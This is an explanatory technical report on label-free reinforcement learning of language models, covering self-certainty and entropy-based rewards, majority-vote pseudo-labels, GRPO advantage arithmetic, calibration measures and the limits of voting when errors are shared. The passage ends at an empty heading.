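# Self-Certainty and Low-Entropy Rewards in Label-Free Reinforcement Learning of Language Models

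## What is label-free reinforcement learning, and what would it replace?

Label-free reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving a language model's reasoning without an answer key. The model attempts a question several times. The training program scores each attempt using quantities from the model itself, such as how certain it was of its words or how many of its attempts reached the same answer, and updates the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Most of the work dates from spring 2025 onwards. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) named the approach reinforcement learning from internal feedback (RLIF) in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*. Label-free methods would replace, or at least supplement, the older approach, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer against a known solution or runs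 the model's code against tests.

### Tokens, rollouts and two kinds of model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities form the next-token distribution. To produce a response, the software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, computes a new distribution and repeats. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because the draws are random, the same question can yield different responses. A complete response is called a rollout.

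A next-token distribution can be peaked or flat. Nearly all the probability is on one token after "2 + 2 =", but it is spread over many reasonable continuations after "The best way to start is".

Developers first train a base model on trillions of tokens of text to predict what comes next. A base model continues text but does not reliably follow requests. Further training on curated pairs of instructions and good responses turns it into an instruction-tuned model. Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. Where a program can check the answer, ground-truth training uses that check as the reward instead of the second model's predictions.

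### How ground-truth training works

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the program samples a group of rollouts from the current model and gives each one a reward, here 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if it does not. It then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

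advantage of rollout i = (reward of rollout i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of tokens with negative ones. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability very far in a single step.

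If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing, so developers care a lot about difficulty. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered views from 18 people in the industry that builds training tasks. Several wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts at a task.

GRPO also penalises the model for drifting from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting point. The algorithm computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is zero when their probability distributions match and grows as they differ. It then multiplies the divergence by a coefficient and subtracts the result from the objective. The penalty becomes very large when the trained model puts probability on text to which the reference model assigns almost none, so it discourages degenerate outputs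 that happen to score well (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 rollouts per question and set the coefficient at 0.04. Later recipes, including *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), often omit the penalty to encourage exploration. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses correctness as its only reward.

This arithmetic does not depend on where the rewards come from. Zhao and colleagues kept GRPO, with seven rollouts per problem and a KL coefficient of 0.005, and replaced the correctness check with a certainty score. Other methods replace it with a vote among the rollouts.

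Certainty scores are continuous and almost never tie, so dividing by their standard deviation scales up even tiny differences. A group of eight wrong rollouts would produce no update under ground-truth training, but with certainty rewards it produces advantages as large as any other group's, and the update favours the most certain of the eight wrong answers. The KL penalty also matters more, because it is the only term left in the objective that depends on anything other than the current model.

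### Why researchers want to drop the key

Money is the most obvious reason. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a training task with its grader at roughly $200 to $2,000. They also cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on tasks and the simulated environments they run in. In October 2026, recruiters were also offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, and specialists in condensed matter physics $170, to help train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

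These figures make the cost argument look stronger than it is, though. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on, so the label often costs less than the computing. One founder told them that the main bottleneck is keeping quality up while scaling, and label-free methods would still need good questions.

A better reason to train without labels is that it could cover more tasks. Zhao and colleagues point out that a mathematics answer key requires expert annotation, while checking code requires thorough test suites and somewhere to run them. Many other tasks have no checker. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of creative writing, open-ended questions and long interactions with software, where several outcomes may be valid and their quality depends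 on context. Some label-free rewards extend to these tasks more easily than others. A certainty score can be computed for any text, but a vote requires answers that a program can compare, which an essay does not provide.

The most ambitious reason to train without labels is that reliable ground truth becomes increasingly infeasible to obtain as models reach or pass human expertise in specialised fields, as He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*. Something like this already happens in physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded answers that benchmarks had marked wrong and separated real model errors from correct answers rejected because they were written in an equivalent form, and from cases where the problem or reference solution was defective. If those benchmarks had supplied training rewards, models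 would have been penalised for correct work in the last two categories.

The experiments so far provide only indirect evidence about this last case. Nearly all of them use open models of roughly 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics or code, where answer keys are most plentiful. Researchers have little choice, because without a key they could not tell whether accuracy had risen.

### Three things called confidence

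*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) recounts a survey by Geng and colleagues (2024) that separates three measurements this literature calls "confidence."

Certainty over tokens is computed from the next-token distributions along a rollout. It is high when the distributions are peaked or when the sampled tokens had high probability. Computing it requires only one rollout and no further prompts to the model.

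If five of eight rollouts for a question end in "42", that answer has a frequency of 0.625. Estimating answer frequency requires more rollouts than other measures do. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) used ten samples per question to estimate it and only one for each of the other measures.

Stated confidence is what the model writes when a prompt asks for it, for instance "I am 80% sure".

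These measures can give different results for a single question. A model might write eight fluent derivations, each with sharply peaked token distributions, that end in six different answers. Its token certainty is then high and its answer frequency low, yet it may still state 95% confidence if prompted for a number. Yang and colleagues note that the measures describe different things and need not rank outputs in the same order. Stated confidence seems especially unreliable in models that have not been trained to report it well. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three open models and found that fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and that most wrong answers also came with high stated confidence.

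The label-free rewards in the rest of this report are based on certainty over tokens and on answer frequency. None of them directly rewards stated confidence, which is the only kind of confidence most users see.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its rate of being right: among the answers to which it gives 0.7, 70% are correct. The standard summary of how far it falls short is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

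ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives a confidence of 0.9 on five of them and gets three right, an accuracy of 0.6. It gives a confidence of 0.6 on the other five and gets two right, an accuracy of 0.4. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0.2, and each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.25. The model is overconfident in both bins. ECE depends on the choice of bins, which is a reason for caution when comparing values from different papers.

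Discrimination, a separate property, is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means confidence does no better than chance. The ten-question example has 25 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 9 pairs and ties in 12, so the AUROC is (9 + 6)/25, or 0.6.

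If the model gives the same five right and five wrong answers a confidence of 0.5 each, its ECE is zero because it is right half the time, and its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is tied. If it instead gives every right answer 0.99 and every wrong one 0.95, its AUROC is a perfect 1. But with bins a tenth wide, all ten answers fall in the top bin, where average confidence is 0.97 and accuracy is 0.5, so its ECE is 0.47. Raising every confidence by the same amount does not change AUROC (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*).

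Real models show both patterns. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), confidence separated right from wrong answers well across several model families, while ECE stayed high. Wang, Luo and colleagues found the reverse when they trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with a reward for matching stated confidence to correctness, which does require an answer key. ECE fell because the model shifted probability among a few confidence values it used often until the average came out right. AUROC did not improve, meaning the model got no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

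For training on certainty, discrimination matters far more than calibration. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so the overall level of confidence drops out of the update and only the ranking and spacing within the group remain. Because GRPO compares rollouts for one question at a time, the model must be more confident in its correct attempts at a question than in its incorrect ones. A high benchmark-wide AUROC does not guarantee this, since a model can achieve one by being sure on easy questions and unsure on hard ones.

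Every method in this field assumes that a model tends to be more confident when it is right. To support this, Zhao and colleagues note that models are less confident on difficult or unfamiliar problems, but that compares different questions, while the algorithm needs to compare answers to the same question. They also cite earlier work in which self-certainty, the score they adopted, helped pick good answers from several candidates for the same question, which is much closer to what the algorithm requires. The starting model may matter as well. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks and that instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse even when accuracy improves, though this is only a hint about how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

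He et al. found that training succeeds when the model's initial confidence aligns with correctness and fails badly when it does not. Yang et al. add a condition from earlier work on entropy rewards, that the model must already give good solutions a useful amount of probability. If it never samples a right answer to a question, ranking its rollouts cannot produce one.

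## How is a model's certainty about its words turned into a reward?

### From classifiers to language models

Certainty-based rewards descend from an older technique for training classifiers, called entropy minimisation. The entropy of a probability distribution measures how spread out it is:

H(p) = − sum over outcomes of p(outcome) × log p(outcome)

Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability and highest when every outcome is equally likely. In 2004, Grandvalet and Bengio proposed a way for a classifier with few labelled examples to learn from unlabelled ones too. They added a penalty for high-entropy predictions on the unlabelled examples to the usual loss on the labelled ones, which pushed the classifier to commit to a single class. Tent, a method from 2020, adapts a trained image classifier to new images without any labels by lowering the entropy of its predictions on them.

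*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, May 2025) applied the idea to language models, with low entropy as the sole objective. Reinforcement learning researchers usually add a bonus for high entropy, so that an agent keeps trying new actions. Agarwal and colleagues reply that the bonus suits an agent learning from scratch, whereas a pretrained model already has much of the ability it needs. They also cite an experiment in which a language model trained only to raise entropy improved for a while before it collapsed. An early gain from training a model to lower entropy is therefore weak evidence that the lower entropy caused it.

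A classifier outputs one probability distribution over a few classes, but a language model outputs one for every token it writes, and a response can run to thousands of tokens. Researchers must therefore choose how to score each distribution and how to combine the scores into one reward.

### The formulas

Token entropy is the closest to the older technique. Agarwal and colleagues compute the entropy at every position and use the negative of the total:

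token entropy reward = − sum over positions of H(next-token distribution)

Their trajectory entropy reward uses only the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually drew:

trajectory entropy reward = sum over positions of log p(sampled token) = log p(whole response)

On average, the log-probability of a sampled token equals the negative entropy, so the second reward is a noisier estimate of the first. Agarwal and colleagues call reinforcement learning with either reward EM-RL. They suggest that token entropy suits problems with long chains of reasoning, where the model could go wrong partway through, and trajectory entropy suits shorter problems with a few plausible solutions. In their main experiments on 7-billion-parameter models, the average scores for the two rewards were within about a point and a half of each other.

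Every term in both formulas is zero or negative, so an extra token can never raise the score, and short responses have an advantage. Later papers usually divide the score by the response's length. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) both do this. Jin and colleagues also give the averaged form for RENT, another token entropy method from 2025.

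Dividing the summed log-probabilities by response length can change which response gets the higher reward. Suppose one response has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, and another has 400 tokens, each with probability 0.95. The short response has the higher sum (−10.5 versus −20.5), but the long one has the higher average (−0.051 versus −0.105). Zhao and colleagues tried both rewards and neither worked. Training on the sum quickly shortened the responses of a 3-billion-parameter model, and training on the average made those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model excessively long.

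Their own method, Intuitor, rewards self-certainty, which measures how far each next-token distribution is from the uniform distribution. With V for the number of tokens in the vocabulary:

self-certainty = average over positions of KL(uniform ‖ next-token distribution)

KL(uniform ‖ p) = − log V − (1/V) × sum over all tokens of log p(token)

The score is zero if the model considers every token equally likely, and it has no upper limit. (Jin and colleagues print the second line with its sign reversed, but the values they measured are positive, as they should be.)

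Zhao and colleagues chose self-certainty partly because, in the earlier work on picking the best of several answers, it was the only confidence measure that became more useful as the number of candidates grew. They cite findings that it is less biased towards long responses than entropy is. They also worried that rewarding low entropy would encourage repetition, because a model stuck in a loop can predict its next word almost perfectly and so has very low entropy. When they rewarded low entropy in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already produced a good deal of repetitive text, the model ended up writing the same character whatever the prompt.

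The formula does not obviously prevent this, since the distributions inside a loop are also far from uniform. The case for self-certainty is therefore mostly empirical, and it varies by model. In Zhang and colleagues' runs on Qwen2.5-3B, self-certainty was the only one of the three length-averaged rewards that did not end in outright collapse. But on Qwen3-4B, token entropy scored by far the best on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

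Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, use the probability of the whole response instead of its logarithm, in a method called RLSC. They start from the chance that two independently sampled responses are identical, which is the sum of p(response)² over all possible responses. To raise it, they weight each sampled response by the probability that the model gave it:

loss = − sum over sampled responses of (p_old(response) + α) × log p(response)

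Here p_old comes from a frozen copy of the model and α is a small constant, for example 0.1, which they add for stability.

Li and colleagues present this as the principle behind majority voting, but a vote compares final answers, while their formula counts two responses as agreeing only if they are the same word for word. Long responses also have tiny probabilities. A 500-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.97 has an overall probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁷, so a constant of 0.1 makes up practically all of its weight. Nearly every long response then counts the same, however confident the model was. Li and colleagues left a full test of the constant to future work, so it is unclear how much, if any, of their improvement comes from confidence.

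van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, score only the final answer. Their measure is the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer:

top-two gap = average over answer tokens of (highest probability − second-highest probability)

They argue that the gap is more reliable than the top probability alone because it takes account of the nearest competitor.

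Their method, RLSF, also differs from Intuitor. A frozen model writes ten candidate solutions to each question, each starting with a different token, and the program ranks them by the gap. These rankings replace human preferences in RLHF. In a second version, the program trains the language model directly on the ranked pairs, without a separate reward model. Jin and colleagues tested the same gap, but they averaged it over every token in the response and used it as a GRPO reward, so their results are only weak evidence about RLSF itself.

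### Where the measures disagree

All these scores rise as a distribution becomes more peaked, but they can disagree about which of two distributions is more certain. Take a vocabulary of four tokens and two possible next-token distributions:

| Measure | A: (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | B: (0.70, 0.298, 0.001, 0.001) | More certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (lower is more certain) | 0.17 | 0.62 | A |
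| Top-two gap | 0.96 | 0.40 | A |
| Log-probability of the likeliest token | −0.03 | −0.36 | A |
| Self-certainty | 2.08 | 2.46 | B |

Self-certainty is higher for B, although most people would say that A is more certain. In B, the model picks the second token about 30% of the time. Self-certainty averages the logarithms of all four probabilities with equal weight, and a very small probability raises the score a lot because its logarithm is a large negative number. The two tokens at 0.001 add 2.76 to B's score, and the two plausible tokens subtract 0.30. Cutting any token's probability by a factor of ten adds about 0.58, even if the token was already very unlikely. Entropy weights each logarithm by the token's own probability, so very unlikely tokens hardly affect it.

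The effect is larger in a real model. Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, and at most positions only a handful are plausible, so almost the whole average comes from tokens that the model would never write. Jin and colleagues measured a self-certainty of about 24 early in the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model built on Qwen2.5, which means the typical token (by geometric mean) had a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. By step 100, training on the four certainty rewards had raised the score to between 31 and 36, which puts the typical probability between 10⁻¹⁸ and 10⁻²¹. This change has almost no direct effect on what the model writes.

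### One Intuitor update

Suppose the program samples four rollouts for one question and their self-certainty scores are 20, 22, 24 and 26. The mean is 23 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Some software divides by three instead of four when computing the variance, which gives a standard deviation of 2.58 and advantages slightly closer to zero. The rest of the update is the same as in ground-truth training, so it also reinforces any bad step in an otherwise confident solution.

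The table compares these advantages with what ground-truth training would assign to the same rollouts in two cases.

| Self-certainty | Intuitor advantage | Ground truth, all four wrong | Ground truth, only the second correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.34 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 22 | −0.45 | 0 | +1.73 |
| 24 | +0.45 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 26 | +1.34 | 0 | −0.58 |

Intuitor reinforces the most confident rollout in both cases. When only the second answer is correct, it also makes that answer less likely.

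In EM-RL, Agarwal and colleagues calculate each rollout's advantage by subtracting the mean reward of the other rollouts, without dividing by the standard deviation. The same four scores would give advantages of −4, −1.33, 1.33 and 4. Tiny differences in certainty therefore produce only tiny advantages, unlike in Intuitor.

### Why not minimise entropy directly?

Entropy is a differentiable function of the model's parameters, so a training program could use it directly as a loss, as Grandvalet and Bengio did. Agarwal and colleagues also tried this in a method called EM-FT, which samples one response per question, computes the entropy at each position and adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

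The total entropy of a response depends on which text the model writes and on how peaked its token distributions are along that text. EM-FT uses entropy as a loss, which sharpens the distributions while treating the text as fixed. EM-RL uses low entropy as a reward, which makes low-entropy responses more likely while treating the measured entropies as fixed. The full derivative of expected entropy is the sum of these two effects, so each method follows only part of it.

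Rewarding low token entropy does not directly sharpen the distribution at any given position. The entropy there is the same whichever token the model then draws, so it gives no information about which token was better. On average, the credit goes to the earlier tokens that led to that position, and the model learns to write text that makes the next words easy to predict. Stating a formula before using it has that effect, and so does repeating the previous sentence. The same applies to self-certainty and the top-two gap, which also depend only on the distributions. Trajectory entropy does depend on the token drawn, so rewarding it sharpens the distribution at that position.

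A direct loss is also sensitive to the exact formula for certainty. Language models compute a raw score, called a logit, for each token, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. For distribution B in the four-token example, a small step to reduce entropy changes the logits in proportion to +0.19, −0.17, −0.006 and −0.006, which raises the leading token and lowers mainly the runner-up. A small step to increase self-certainty changes them in proportion to +0.45, +0.05, −0.25 and −0.25, which raises both plausible tokens and lowers the two that the model would almost never draw.

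Zhao and colleagues compared using self-certainty directly as a loss with using it as a reward. With the loss, self-certainty rose fast and accuracy improved at first, but then the model collapsed. Intuitor, which uses the score only to weight rollouts relative to one another, trained stably and reached higher accuracy. They conclude that direct optimisation lets the model inflate its certainty without getting better at the task. This is consistent with how the two methods update the model. A loss can change every logit at every position, while a reward can act only through responses that the model sampled, and only when some score higher than others.

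Minimising entropy directly can still work over short runs. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used average token entropy as a loss on a single unlabelled question and trained for ten steps. Accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks peaked at around step 10 and then declined, although the loss kept falling. Average scores differed by as much as a factor of two between random seeds, so they repeated each experiment at least 16 times. Agarwal and colleagues found that EM-FT beat the untrained model by about 8 points on average across mathematics and code, though EM-RL did better.

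A third method, EM-INF, reduces entropy without training. Agarwal and colleagues leave the model's parameters unchanged and adjust the logits before each token is drawn, using 5 to 15 small steps that lower their entropy. They stop at a minimum entropy, because otherwise the model would pick its top token every time. Accuracy rose by about 3 points on average, which suggests that part of the effect of entropy training is to make sampling less random.

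### Do the rewards all lower entropy?

In June 2025, Zhang and colleagues tried to show that self-certainty, token entropy and trajectory entropy, each averaged over the response's length, are "partially equivalent". They mean that training on any of the three reduces policy entropy, the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions.

Two of their three proofs assume a tabular softmax policy, which is an imaginary model with a separate, freely adjustable logit for every token in every context. In such a model, a change in one context leaves all the others alone. A neural network uses the same parameters for every context, so an update made for one question also affects the answers to others. Zhang and colleagues then use an approximation, valid for small updates:

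change in entropy ≈ − covariance of (log p(token), change in the token's logit)

In words, entropy falls when an update raises the logits of likely tokens by more than those of unlikely ones.

The result for token entropy does not need this assumption. The expected reward is by definition the negative of policy entropy, so maximising the expected reward minimises the entropy. But this result describes the objective, and reinforcement learning follows only part of the objective's gradient.

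For self-certainty, the derivative of the score with respect to a token's logit is p(token) − 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size. A gradient step that increases the score therefore raises the logits of likely tokens the most, and entropy falls unless the distribution is uniform. This proof treats the score as a loss to differentiate directly, so it does not cover Intuitor's update, which uses the score as a reward.

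The trajectory entropy proof also assumes natural policy gradient, a training method that changes each logit in proportion to its advantage. Zhang and colleagues reason that the most likely responses gain the most, since the reward is the response's log-probability divided by its length. This is true if all responses have the same length, but it can fail otherwise, as with the 100-token and 400-token responses above, where the less likely response had the higher average log-probability.

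The experiments support the conclusion better than the proofs do. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, entropy fell steadily under all three rewards and closely tracked the average reward. Jin and colleagues found the same when they trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model on code with each of these rewards and with the top-two gap. Average trajectory entropy fell from 1.05 at step 10 to 0.10–0.21 at step 100, depending on the reward. Under ground-truth training, it was still 0.92 at step 100, and self-certainty had barely changed.

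## How do majority votes replace an answer key?

A voting reward depends only on the model's final answers, not on how certain it was of its words. The training program samples many rollouts for a question, finds the most common answer and treats it as correct. Researchers call this answer a pseudo-label.

### The voting loop

Each training step has five parts:

1. The program samples a group of rollouts for each question from the current model.
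2. It extracts the final answer from each rollout, usually from a box in which the prompt told the model to write it.
3. It counts the answers and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label.
4. Rollouts whose answer matches the pseudo-label get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
5. An algorithm such as GRPO updates the model, and the changed model casts the votes in the next step.

Earlier self-training methods usually took one round of votes from a fixed model and trained on the results. When the vote is repeated at every training step, the pseudo-labels can improve or deteriorate with the model.

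Two methods from spring 2025 use this loop. One is *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), published in April by Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025). It trains a model on a benchmark's questions, without the answers, and then measures accuracy on the same questions. The majority vote counts all 64 rollouts for a question, but the update uses only 32 of them, which saves computation. Because the benchmarks are small, training makes 10 passes over the 500 problems of MATH500 and 80 over the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American high school mathematics competition. The models ranged from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

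In May, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) applied the same reward to ordinary training sets in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. Their method, Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), samples 32 rollouts for each of 16 questions per step. Their largest training set has 17,398 competition problems, and they tested their one 7-billion-parameter model on different problems. The vote excludes rollouts in which the program cannot find an answer. Reinforcement learning with an answer key typically samples 16 to 64 rollouts per question anyway, so voting adds no computation.

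In both methods, the reward depends only on whether the rollouts match one another. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model that gave the same answer to every question would earn the maximum reward.

### Eight rollouts, four possible keys

Suppose that five of eight rollouts answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 9. The pseudo-label is 12, so the five rollouts get 1 and the other three get 0. How many of these rewards match what an answer key would have given depends on the correct answer:

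| Correct answer | Five rollouts with 12 (reward 1) | Two rollouts with 15 (reward 0) | One rollout with 9 (reward 0) | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | correct | correct | correct | 8 of 8 |
| 15 | incorrect | incorrect | correct | 1 of 8 |
| 9 | incorrect | correct | incorrect | 2 of 8 |
| Another number | incorrect | correct | correct | 3 of 8 |

The update is the same in all four cases. GRPO gives each rollout that answered 12 an advantage of +0.77 and every other rollout −1.29. A unanimous vote produces no update, even if the answer is wrong.

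When the pseudo-label is wrong, only the rollouts that match it and those that have the right answer get incorrect rewards. If few rollouts fall into either group, most of the rewards are still correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. The most frequent answer accounted for 16.6% of the model's answers, so most rollouts were wrong, differed from the pseudo-label and correctly got 0.

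They offer this as a reason why TTRL can work on questions that the model usually gets wrong, but rewards that are 92% correct can still reinforce wrong answers. Suppose two of eight rollouts answer 12, the other six give six different answers, and all eight are wrong. The vote makes 12 the pseudo-label, so six of the eight rewards are correct. Yet GRPO gives the two 12s an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, so the update makes a wrong answer more likely. Whenever the pseudo-label is wrong, every rollout with a reward of 1 is wrong too.

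### Soft votes and semantic entropy

A majority vote treats a close second like an answer that came up once. EMPO, which Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, instead rewards each rollout by the popularity of its answer. The program groups rollouts whose answers mean the same thing into clusters and computes:

reward of a rollout = number of rollouts in its cluster / number of rollouts sampled

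The table compares the GRPO advantages under the two rewards for two ways in which eight rollouts might split.

| Split | Rollouts giving the answer | Majority-vote advantage | EMPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–2–1 | 5 | +0.77 | +0.76 |
| 5–2–1 | 2 | −1.29 | −1.07 |
| 5–2–1 | 1 | −1.29 | −1.68 |
| 4–3–1 | 4 | +1.00 | +0.77 |
| 4–3–1 | 3 | −1.00 | −0.26 |
| 4–3–1 | 1 | −1.00 | −2.32 |

EMPO and majority voting produce similar updates when one answer clearly wins the vote. In a close vote, EMPO hardly penalises the runner-up, which limits the damage if the runner-up is right. But it penalises rare answers more heavily than majority voting does, including a right answer that came up only once.

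EMPO (entropy minimized policy optimization) is named after semantic entropy, the entropy of the clusters' shares of the rollouts, which researchers had already used to detect unreliable answers. Semantic entropy is zero if all the rollouts agree, 0.90 for the 5–2–1 split and 2.08 if all eight answers differ. The EMPO reward minimises it only approximately. Averaged over the group, the reward is the sum of the squared shares, or 0.47 for the 5–2–1 split. This is the chance that two rollouts picked at random with replacement have the same answer. A reward equal to the logarithm of the cluster's share would average exactly to the negative of semantic entropy. The sum of squared shares is highest, and semantic entropy lowest, when every rollout agrees. Li and colleagues' RLSC starts from the same sum, computed for whole responses.

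Zhang, Wu and colleagues also skip questions with very high semantic entropy, because the answers are probably unreliable, and questions with very low semantic entropy, because more training could make the model overconfident. Later methods have similar filters. For example, *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates reworded versions of a question only if the majority's share is between 0.125 and 0.875.

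### Why agreement on answers differs from certainty about words

The probability that a model gives a particular answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that end in it. There are far too many to add up, so voting methods sample some responses and use the answer's frequency among them as an estimate. Small samples give rough estimates. If an answer's true probability is 0.5, the standard error is 0.18 with eight responses and 0.06 with 64.

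Token entropy and answer entropy are related. On average, the token entropies along a response add up to the entropy of the whole response, and that entropy has two parts:

entropy of the response = entropy of the answer + entropy of the response given the answer

The second part covers the ways of reaching and wording the same answer, and it is usually much larger. If a model writes 500-token responses with an average token entropy of 0.2, the entropy of the response is about 100, while a 5–2–1 split has an answer entropy of 0.9. More than 99% of the total therefore comes from the second part.

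A token entropy reward such as RENT, from *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), therefore depends mostly on a response's wording and reasoning steps. A model that always reached the same answer would have zero answer entropy, but its token entropy could still be high if its derivations varied.

Under voting, the reward depends only on the final answer, so a long rollout and a short one with the same answer score the same, and repeating a sentence adds nothing. According to He and colleagues, this is why voting avoids token-level artifacts. But voting also gives full reward to a faulty derivation that ends in the most common answer.

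### When a majority beats a single rollout

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why a vote can be wrong. The answer that the model is most likely to give may itself be wrong, or the sample may happen to favour a different answer from the most likely one. More rollouts fix only the sampling problem. For a question with two possible answers, where m is the number of rollouts and p is the chance that a single rollout is right, they show that:

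chance that the vote misses the model's most likely answer ≤ exp(−2m(p − ½)²)

The vote therefore settles on the model's most likely answer as m grows. That helps if p is above one half and hurts if it is below:

| Chance that one rollout is right | Majority of 9 is right | Majority of 31 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as it is more common than any single wrong answer. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and scatters the rest over dozens of others, a vote over many rollouts will almost always be right, although most of the rollouts are wrong. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and one tempting wrong answer 45% of the time, the vote will usually be wrong.

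Wang, Wang and colleagues note that a large majority of a model's votes can go to a wrong answer, and that without outside information, there is no way to tell from the votes whether the majority is right.

### Shared errors

The usual argument for voting is the Condorcet jury theorem, under which a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as voters are added. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's original assumptions: voters choose between two options, are equally competent, are more likely to be right than wrong, and vote independently.

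Rollouts are independent draws, but they all come from the same model, so if the model has a misconception about a question, every rollout is likely to reflect it. Applying the theorem with the model's average accuracy would therefore be a mistake, because accuracy varies from question to question.

Suppose a model answers two-option questions and is right 80% of the time on four fifths of them and 30% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 70%, and the theorem would suggest that a large enough vote is practically always right. In fact, a large vote is right on the first group and wrong on the second, for an accuracy of 80%. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general result: as voters are added, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which each voter is right less than half the time. It also gives a formula for how many independent voters a correlated group is worth:

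effective number of voters = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation between voters)

In the example, the correlation is about 0.19. The vote share from 32 rollouts varies as much as it would with 4.6 independent voters. With 64 rollouts, the equivalent number is 4.9, and adding more rollouts never raises it above about 5.3.

Voters from different models should share fewer errors than repeated samples from one model. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested this on 12 candidate solutions per question from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than those in most label-free training experiments. Selecting by agreement across different models found the right solution more often than selecting by agreement within the one model on all seven benchmarks, and on one benchmark accuracy rose from 36.7% to 56.7%. Different models can still make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polled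 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

Multiple-choice questions probably make shared errors worse, because there are only a few wrong options, while a wrong numerical answer can be almost anything. This may be one reason TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 by 27 points but lowered it slightly on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions. The model's specialisation in mathematics is another possible reason.

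### Tasks without a comparable answer

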